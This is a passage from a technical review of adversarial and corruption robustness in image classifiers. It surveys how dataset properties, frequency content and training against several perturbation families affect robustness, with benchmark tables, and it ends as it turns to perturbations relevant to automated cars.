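| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing because the visible content of each image consistently indicates the wrong label, so a model that learned from that content would do worse than chance on the test set. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations, which must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs.

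In another experiment, researchers changed the data and kept the training ordinary. For each original training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained model responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a model with good accuracy under attack, while images made in the same way using a normally trained model produced one with almost no accuracy under attack. The dataset can therefore supply robustness without adversarial training on it, although building it required training a robust model first.

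They acknowledge that their account does not cover every adversarial perturbation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. If bugs are common, choosing the right frequencies for a dataset would still leave part of the problem unsolved, because a blind spot need not correspond to any pattern in the data.

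### Why adversarial training adapts better

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does to Gaussian classes like those in the two-band model. With an ℓ2 attacker and a small budget, the trained model behaves as if the noise covariance were not the true $\Sigma_*$ but

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

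where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. The formula adds noise in every direction, which matters most where there was little to begin with.

Take $1/\lambda = 0.01$ as an illustration. On dataset A, the assumed variance of the low band barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.27, but that of the high band rises from 0.000625 to 0.0128. The high band's weight falls from 80 to 3.9 and the low band's only from 4 to 3.7. Against the original attacker, this classifier scores about 95% on A. It also scores about 95% on B, because the formula treats the bands alike and finds the fragile one from the data. (The illustration is loose, since the formula assumes an ℓ2 budget and the attacker here has a separate limit for each band.)

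In Bernhard and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training gave almost the same adversarial accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10. This is probably because adversarial training, unlike a frequency constraint, does not require guessing which frequency band is fragile.

### Networks put their boundaries where the data differ

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how far images are from this boundary in chosen directions. They define the margin in a set of directions as the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation along those directions that changes the answer. In the two-band model, the best ordinary classifier on A has an average score of 8, so the typical margin is $8/4 = 2$ in the low band and $8/80 = 0.1$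 in the high band.

To test whether small margins mark the directions a network uses, researchers built a dataset with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the classes. The trained network's median margin was 2.5 in that direction and 12.4 in the other 99 combined. For real images, they measured margins in frequency bands of the cosine transform. Margins on MNIST and ImageNet were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while those on CIFAR-10 were more even.

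This pattern could have come from the networks, since convolution might favour low frequencies whatever the images contain. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained again, which is the change from A to B on real data. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. The new margins did not exactly mirror the originals, so the architecture has some influence, but the data have more. On CIFAR-10, the swap had little visible effect because the margins were already fairly even.

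Removing the high frequencies from CIFAR-10's training images increased the network's margins in high-frequency directions. Larger margins in those directions alone do not make a network robust, because an attacker can perturb an image in whichever direction has the smallest margin.

They also observed that adversarial training on ImageNet increased the margin most at high frequencies, where it was already much larger than the perturbations used in training. This does not fit the two-band model, which would predict the largest change in the direction that the attacker exploits.

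The swap would also be a good test of frequency constraints. It preserves the ℓ2 distance between images, so an ℓ2 attacker faces the same problem before and after, apart from the limits on pixel values. If a low-frequency constraint helped on ordinary SVHN and failed on swapped SVHN, the natural explanation would be the signal's position in the frequency spectrum. Convolutional networks may learn swapped images less well, so the comparison would need an adversarially trained control.

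Frequency shortcuts make it harder to choose a single low-pass cutoff. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough to recognise a class in the training data, so a network learns to use it and little else. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) reports that networks first learn whichever frequencies distinguish the classes best, and that these can be low or high. A shortcut can be a texture or a shape. Larger networks and data augmentation did not fully prevent shortcuts, and some still worked on test sets from other sources, where ordinary accuracy would not reveal them. Because each shortcut is specific to a class, a low-pass constraint could suit one class in a dataset and remove the main cue for another.

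### The same pictures with different pixel values

Frequency is only one way in which datasets differ. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed robustness by altering pixel values while keeping the pictures recognisable. Their starting point is that a reversible change to the images does not affect the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier could undo it. But an attacker's budget applies to the changed images, which the change may have moved closer to the decision boundary.

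They give an extreme example with images spread uniformly over all possible pixel values. If the label depends only on whether the first pixel is above 1/2, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ can succeed on a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of images. A reversible transformation of the images can make the label depend instead on whether the average of all $d$ pixels is above 1/2. The attacker can then shift every pixel slightly in the same direction and succeed on at least a fraction $1 - 1/(4d\varepsilon^2)$ of images. For $d = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the success rate rises from 6% to at least 92%, though a perfect classifier exists in both cases.

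For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes each pixel value $x$ towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

At $p = 2$, values stay the same. At $p = 16$, 0.6 becomes 0.91 and 0.4 becomes 0.09. New models were trained and tested at each level of $p$, with PGD at 8/255.

| Saturation level $p$ | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Adversarial accuracy, adversarial training |
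|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Between the original images and $p = 16$, ordinary clean accuracy fell by two points and adversarial accuracy rose by 36. Smoothing MNIST lowered adversarial accuracy instead, from 95.1% to 83.1% at the heaviest smoothing, while ordinary clean accuracy went from 99.3% to 99.0%. Changing the exposure of CIFAR-10 images also changed adversarial accuracy considerably but hardly affected ordinary clean accuracy. Two cameras with different settings could therefore produce datasets on which the same defence gets different scores.

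Some of these figures may be too high because they were measured with PGD, but that can't explain the whole effect. Ding and colleagues trained a model on a version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, and proved that no attack with a budget of 0.3 could raise its error rate above 3%. On ordinary MNIST, the same method could only guarantee an error rate of at most 37.7%.

These results do not support saturating camera images before classifying them, because the attacker in these experiments acts after saturation. An attacker who altered the image before saturation could move a pixel from 0.53 to 0.47, and saturation at $p = 16$ would enlarge that change to a drop from about 0.85 to 0.15.

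Ding and colleagues found that the distance between classes does not fully explain why saturation raises adversarial accuracy. Saturation could help by pushing the classes further apart while the budget stays fixed, much like raising the signal in the two-band model. But when they rescaled versions of MNIST to have the same average distance between classes, adversarial accuracy was still 89.6% for a smoothed version, 94.9% for the original and 98.5% for the rounded one. They also suspected that pixels near 0 or 1 leave an attacker less room, but letting the attacker exceed those limits made almost no difference, and they did not find a full explanation.

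### How much robustness a dataset allows

A defence might do badly on a dataset because no classifier could do better. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, show how to check this for two equally common classes. If an attacker can turn an image of a 3 and an image of a 7 into the same picture, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. To find the lowest possible error on a sample of images:

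1. Link every pair of images, one from each class, that lie within twice the budget of each other.
2. Match as many linked pairs as possible, using each image at most once.
3. Count one unavoidable error per matched pair.

With 2,000 images per class and 400 matched pairs, every classifier would have an error of at least 400 in 4,000, or 10%. They prove that some classifier reaches this bound.

For Gaussian classes, a formula gives the best possible adversarial accuracy. An ℓ∞ attacker reduces the signal in each direction by the budget, and removes it where it is smaller than the budget. In dataset A that leaves 0.9 in the low band and nothing in the high band, so the limit is $\Phi(0.9/0.5)$, or 96.4%, which the low-band classifier already reaches. B has the same limit, which a high-band classifier reaches, so the two datasets are equally easy to defend. A low-frequency constraint fails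 on B only because it protects the wrong band.

Real datasets also seem to allow far more robustness than current methods achieve. Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 attacker. The attacker needed a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two to reduce every classifier to guessing. Yet adversarial training stopped working at a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST.

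Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class.

| Dataset | Typical budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094, without three faulty images |
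| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

They prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and also robust to every perturbation of size $r$. This classifier picks the class whose nearest possible image is closest. An image moved by $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so its classification doesn't change, except possibly in an exact tie. All four datasets meet the condition at their usual perturbation sizes. But the measurements cover only the collected images, while the classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class.

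Class separation cannot explain why the low-frequency constraint appeared to work on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10, because SVHN's classes are closer together. They are separated by 3 times the perturbation budget, compared with 6.8 times for CIFAR-10.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier for balanced classes can exist only if each class occupies a tiny part of the space of possible images. An image is safe from an attacker only if it lies at least $\varepsilon$ inside the region the classifier assigns to its class, and shrinking a region in many dimensions removes nearly all of its volume. For example, a ball in 3,072 dimensions whose radius shrinks by 1% keeps about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume. Conversely, a robust classifier exists if the small regions of different classes are also mostly $2\varepsilon$ apart. The proofs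 use the ℓ2 norm and give no general way to train the classifier.

This helps to reconcile robust classifiers with earlier proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. Those proofs assume that the data are spread out. For example, Ding and colleagues show that if images were spread evenly over all pixel values and ten classes were equally common, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could fool any perfectly accurate classifier on at least 94% of images. Real photographs are far from evenly spread. The term "concentration" also appears in papers on inevitability, but there it means that most of a spread-out distribution lies close to any large region. That makes robustness harder, whereas concentration in Pal and colleagues' sense makes it possible.

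### The number of training images

Even if robust classifiers exist for these datasets, training may have too few examples to find them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, with a signal of about 1 per dimension and noise $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but against an ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed budget, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$.

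This happens because an attacker can make small errors in the weights add up. Averaging $n$ examples gives each weight an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Without an attacker, these errors mostly cancel, and the signal adds up to about $d$. But an attacker can shift every dimension in the harmful direction, which reduces the signal by about $\varepsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The signal exceeds this loss only if $n$ is greater than roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image, but these are not predictions, since real images are not Gaussian.

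The requirement disappears in Schmidt and colleagues' second model, where every pixel is either −1 or +1. Rounding each pixel to the nearer value then undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. They tested this by putting a fixed thresholding layer at the front of real networks. On MNIST, which is nearly black and white, ordinary training with this layer came close to the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference. The effect of this defence therefore also depends on the dataset, but for a reason unrelated to frequency.

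CIFAR-10 shows signs of having too little training data for robustness. In one experiment, an adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but scored only 47% on attacked test images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving long before adversarial accuracy did as training images were added. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation, based on experiments with provably robust classifiers.

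*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews evidence that high-quality synthetic images make adversarial training more efficient, while low-quality ones limit the benefit of adding more images. If so, two teams could train the same defence with images from different generators and get different scores on the same test set.

### What can be measured before training

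A developer can measure several of these causes from the images and their labels alone, before training a model. These measurements include the spectrum, the distribution of pixel values, the distance between classes and Bhagoji and colleagues' bound. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes several ways of estimating a dataset's best possible robustness from its concentration. Such measurements can rule out a perturbation budget if many images of different classes lie within twice that budget of each other. They are much worse at predicting what a particular defence will achieve, as the distances for SVHN and CIFAR-10 show.

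Training a network is the only way to find out which features it will use, how large its margins will be and where its blind spots will lie. The number of images needed also can't be known beforehand, because the theory gives only the rate at which that number grows for simple distributions, with no usable constants for photographs.

For a frequency constraint, the most useful quantity would be the one from the two-band model, which is the size of each band's signal relative to the attacker's budget. Subtracting one class's average image from another's can give a poor estimate of this signal, because real classes differ in more than their averages. A house number can be light on dark or dark on light, so averaging many of them may leave almost nothing of the digit. A more realistic approach is to train small networks on filtered copies of the data, as Bernhard and colleagues did, and then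 attack them one band at a time. The attacks are needed because filtering alone would not distinguish the two bands of dataset A, which predict the label equally well until someone attacks them.

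## Whether robustness to one perturbation family carries over to another

Attacking a dataset band by band under an ℓ∞ budget reveals the features that are fragile under that budget, but rotating an image or lowering its contrast disturbs different features. Robustness mostly carries over between perturbation families that change an image in similar ways. When two families differ, training against one can even lower accuracy on the other.

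### Why resisting one norm can mean failing another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, construct a dataset on which no classifier can resist two kinds of perturbation at once. One kind has an ℓ∞ budget. The other has an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can spend all of it on a single value. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

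- $x_0$ equals the label $y$ (+1 or −1) with some fixed probability above one half, and $-y$ otherwise.
- $x_1, \dots, x_d$ each equal $\eta y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for a constant $\alpha$.

If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, then $\eta = 0.02$. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore matches the label 97.7% of the time.

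An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.04$ can shift every weak feature, which moves the sum by 400 and reverses it, but can hardly change $x_0$. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn $x_0$ from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses $x_0$ therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker but fails against the ℓ1 attacker, while one that uses the sum resists the ℓ1 attacker but fails against the ℓ∞ attacker.

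Using both features does not help. After the ℓ∞ attack, an input of class +1 has an $x_0$ that still favours +1 and weak features that favour −1. After the ℓ1 attack, an input of class −1 has the same distribution. Any prediction for such an input is wrong for one of the two classes, and the same is true with the classes swapped. Every classifier therefore has an error of at least 50% averaged over the two attacks, no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove almost the same result for ℓ∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts.

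### What training on several families costs

The size of the trade-off on real images has to be measured experimentally, because photographs are not built like this dataset. Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several families in two ways. For each image, their "avg" version trains on one perturbation from every family, while their "max" version trains only on the perturbation with the highest loss. They scored each model against the union of the families, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

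The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, and the ℓ1 budget was 2000/255, enough to change seven colour values from 0 to 1. Rotations went up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. The last row gives the lower of two specialist models' scores, each measured against the model's own family. A joint model would reach that score if combining the families did not reduce robustness.

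| Training | Accuracy on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Accuracy on ℓ∞ and rotation-shift |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other family only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| No trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks has almost no robustness to either union of attacks. Joint training recovers most of the loss and ends about five points below the last row. Robustness can also transfer in only one direction. The model trained only against ℓ1 attacks kept 53.4% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, while the ℓ∞-trained model did badly under the ℓ1 attack.

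*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which uses a different method to train on several norms, cautions that random restarts of the attacks could lower Tramèr and Boneh's scores. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 20 restarts for its main gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, so the scores may be more reliable than this warning implies.

Joint training did worse on MNIST, although it is usually the easier dataset. Separate models resisted ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations well, but a single model trained on all three had only 52% accuracy against gradient-free attacks. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the failure to thresholding, which Schmidt and colleagues had used deliberately. The network's first layer learned to ignore any value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and a small ℓ∞ change cannot lift them over the threshold, which makes the dataset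 easy to defend in that norm. The same thresholding hinders joint training, because an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can lift a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD cannot find a direction to move in and the model looks robust when it isn't.

A model that resists each family separately may also still be vulnerable to mixtures of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker pixel perturbation with a smaller rotation and shift, the "max" model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only three points.

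### Better on noise, worse on fog

Similar trade-offs appear without an attacker. Yin and colleagues tested three models on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C: one with ordinary training, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one with adversarial training. The scores are averages over five levels of corruption severity.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training |
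|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

Noise augmentation shows the clearest trade-off, gaining 25 points on shot noise and losing 25 on contrast. Adversarial training lost 17 points on fog. It lost only 5 points on contrast, less than the 9 it lost on unaltered images, so this model is weak evidence that adversarial training hurts performance on contrast in particular. An earlier adversarially trained model that Yin and colleagues cite did much worse, with accuracy falling from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe contrast change.

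Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the summary score. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error, the benchmark's standard measure, was 8% worse than the ordinary model's. This measure divides the model's error on each corruption by a baseline model's error before averaging. Error rose from 10% to 27% on fog, a ratio of 2.7, and fell from 46% to 31% on impulse noise, a ratio of 0.7. The ratio gives most weight to damage in conditions that the original model handled well, which may be appropriate for a car that already drives safely in light fog.

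Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. For each corruption $C$ they computed the share of the change that lies at high frequencies,

$$\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2}$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter. Noise has a high share, while fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low frequencies. Both kinds of training make a model rely more on low frequencies, and both tended to help most on corruptions with a high share and to hurt on those with a low one.

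However, robustness does not always transfer between perturbations with matching frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a model on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on the benchmark's fog images fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies contain so much of a photograph's content.

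Their results also show one defence having opposite effects on two datasets. They put a high-pass filter in front of a network and trained the two together. On CIFAR-10 this lowered accuracy on fog from 90.0% to 88.1% and on contrast from 82.3% to 78.1%. On ImageNet it raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%. The architectures also differed, and filters can't be matched exactly across such different image sizes. Still, a developer who had tested the filter only on CIFAR-10 would have rejected something that helps with fog on ImageNet.

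### Measuring how close training came to the test

If transfer depends on similarity, measuring similarity would help. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measure how similar corruptions are to data augmentations, which are random changes to the training images. They noticed that models trained with shifted and rotated images did better on motion blur, although no training image was blurred. The augmentation overlaid several shifted copies of the same image, which looks a lot like blur.

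Their measure, the minimal sample distance, needs a trained network, some images, and code for the augmentation and the corruption.

1. Train a network on the task with only its default augmentation. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers in its last hidden layer for image $x$.
2. Choose a fixed random sample of training images. Mintun and colleagues used 100.
3. Describe any alteration $t$ by how far it moves those numbers on average: $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x[h(t(x)) - h(x)]$.
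4. Draw many random instances of the corruption (they used 100), compute $f$ for each, and average the results to get the corruption's centre.
5. Draw many random instances of the augmentation (they used 100,000) and compute $f$ for each.
6. Take the distance from the corruption's centre to the nearest augmentation:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\|_2$$

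Suppose the hidden layer outputs two numbers, the corruption's centre is at (4, 0), and three sampled augmentations are at (0, 3), (1, 1) and (4, 1). Their distances from the centre are 5, 3.2 and 1, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The mean of the three augmentations' positions is 2.9 from the centre, which would suggest a poorer match.

Mintun and colleagues chose the minimal sample distance over the distance between averages because of an experiment in which they trained models on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between averages grew steadily, but the error and the minimal sample distance stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network apparently needs only a few similar examples, so a broad augmentation can prepare it for several corruptions at once.

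To test whether the distance predicts error, they trained a model with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine simple image transformations and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, and the distance also failed to predict how well AutoAugment, a learned mixture of transformations, would perform on fog. These failures are a problem for driving, where lighting and fog matter a great deal.

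They then built a harder test of generalisation, ImageNet-C-bar. From 30 new corruptions they selected the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C, at severities that gave a model with default augmentation about the same error as on ImageNet-C (57.7% compared with 58.1%). The table shows how much each method reduced error relative to that model, in percentage points.

| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
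|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (images repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| ANT (noise learned adversarially) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix (blended simple transformations) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Five models whose robustness came from architecture or training data rather than augmentation did about as well on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C, or better, so the new set is not simply harder.

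Even the remaining gains depend on which corruptions are in the set. Without two of the ten, a noise pattern and a checkerboard, the error would have been 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4% for the default model. The noise pattern resembles impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, yet the measured distance between them is large. A large distance is a reason to test a corruption, but it does not prove that the corruption is new to the model.

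An auditor who knows how a developer augmented the training images can compute the distance without retraining the developer's model. The computation takes about ten million passes through a small network at Mintun and colleagues' sample sizes. The features should come from a network trained on the auditor's own data, because two alterations that move the features in the same direction on CIFAR-10 may not on road scenes.

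### Attacks that the developer did not train on

The minimal sample distance concerns random corruptions. To test worst-case transfer, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that developers are asked not to train on. Its six attacks were ℓ1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, and optimised fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped pattern).

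Attacks of different kinds have no common unit of strength, so Kang and colleagues scaled each result by what a specialist can achieve. A model's score against attack $A$ is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy at strength $\varepsilon_k$ and ATA is the best accuracy they could get by adversarial training against that same attack. A score near 100 means that the model does as well as specialists without having trained on the attack.

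On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average score of 14.0 over the six attacks. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 raised it to 42.3, so a good deal of robustness did carry over. But larger training budgets reversed the gain:

| ℓ∞ training budget | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
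| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Someone choosing a model by its ℓ∞ score would pick the third row, even though the second does better on everything else. ℓ2 training transferred more widely, with a best average of 50.7.

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a much larger version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). Each attack now turns an image $x$ into $A(x, \delta)$, where $\delta$ is a set of adjustable settings, and PGD searches for the most harmful settings within a budget. The settings are the brightness of individual flakes in the snow attack, and the colours of polygons laid over the picture in the kaleidoscope attack. The new score, UA2, is the plain average accuracy over eight attacks, so it is not comparable with the 2019 scores.

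| Model | Unaltered | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
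| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% |

DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on many unlabelled images, has the highest average without any adversarial training. (Another table in the paper lists its ℓ∞ accuracy as 27.7%, which is probably its UA2 score copied into the wrong column.) ConvNeXt-V2-large has no ℓ∞ robustness, yet its average is almost twice that of the ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ training, so an ℓ∞ test alone would rank these models badly.

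DINOv2 and the adversarially trained ViT-base have average scores within two points of each other on UA2, but DINOv2 is 38 points better on kaleidoscope and 38 points worse on JPEG. Neither model is more robust to both, so a buyer would need to know which kind of change is likely.

### One model against 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 published CIFAR-10 defences against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included perturbations limited by the three norms or by a perceptual distance, colour shifts, small displacements of pixels and elastic warping. As in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, each score is a percentage of what a specialist model achieves, in this case a ResNet-18 trained against that attack alone. The paper reports the average and minimum scores across all 180 attacks.

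The best average was 67.76 and the best minimum was 3.30. Against its worst attack, the model with the best minimum kept only about a thirtieth of the specialist's accuracy. A classifier that always answered "cat" would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack, so it would score at least 10. All the defences therefore failed in the worst case, and the differences in their worst-case ranking mean little. Warping and pixel displacement were the hardest attacks to resist. Even averaged over attack strengths, no defence scored above 38.48 on elastic warping.

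Some of Dai and colleagues' findings contradict advice that holds for a single norm. Larger networks usually gain more ℓ∞ robustness from adversarial training, but in their experiments with perceptual perturbations, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher over the full set of attacks than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the minimum, apparently because of elastic warping.

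### When robustness does carry over

Training on many perturbation families can improve a model's accuracy on one it has never seen. Yin and colleagues left out one CIFAR-10-C corruption at a time, trained on all the others at the same severity, and tested on the missing one. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 72.7% to 94.5% on Gaussian blur. Both closely resemble corruptions that stayed in training. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, although it had less room to improve. Accuracy on contrast rose eight points, so the benefit is not confined to noise and blur. Each result comes from a separate model, trained with one corruption left out at one severity.

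AutoAugment is better evidence for broad transfer, because its designers tuned it for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes them, and AutoAugment still raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 86.1%. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, including fog (to 94.6%) and contrast (to 95.3%), the two on which noise augmentation had reduced accuracy.

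More training data also raises average scores. The defence with the highest average score in Dai and colleagues' ranking, 67.76, was trained against three norms with extra images. Without the extra images, the same method scored 63.54, lower than a model trained against ℓ2 alone with a million synthetic images, which scored 65.44. In a controlled comparison, adding a million synthetic images clearly raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.

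Large-scale pre-training seems to transfer to unfamiliar corruptions better than augmentation does. A large network pre-trained on loosely labelled images had 20 points less error than Mintun and colleagues' default model, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet-C and 18.5 points less on ImageNet-C-bar, so it kept over nine-tenths of its advantage. The network was also much bigger than the ResNet-50, so the advantage could come from size, data or both. Kaufmann and colleagues' results hint that data matter apart from size. ConvNeXt-V2-large, pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, had a UA2 score of 19.2%, compared with 17.7% for the bigger ConvNeXt-V2-huge without the extra data.

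Newer defences have not removed the trade-off. TaFD, from 2026, had a better average than its rivals on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy under APGD was just over half that of a defence trained against APGD alone. The MultiRobustBench website has rankings only for CIFAR-10, so it is little help in judging models built for larger images.

The newest models Kaufmann and colleagues tested date from 2023, so their results don't show how far the larger pre-trained models of 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap. A higher average on ImageNet-UA would not be enough to show progress, since DINOv2 ranked first while classifying only one image in seven correctly under the snow attack.

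## Choosing perturbations from operating conditions, hazards and attackers

Robustness carries over unevenly between perturbation families, so testing a few convenient ones does not show that an automated car can handle the rest. Its makers have to work out which changes its sensors will meet and how strong those changes will be. Engineers can start from the conditions the car is meant to drive in, the accidents they want to prevent, or what an attacker could access. Each starting point reveals changes that the others miss, but all three are more useful for listing changes than for setting their strength.

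### From operating conditions to image changes

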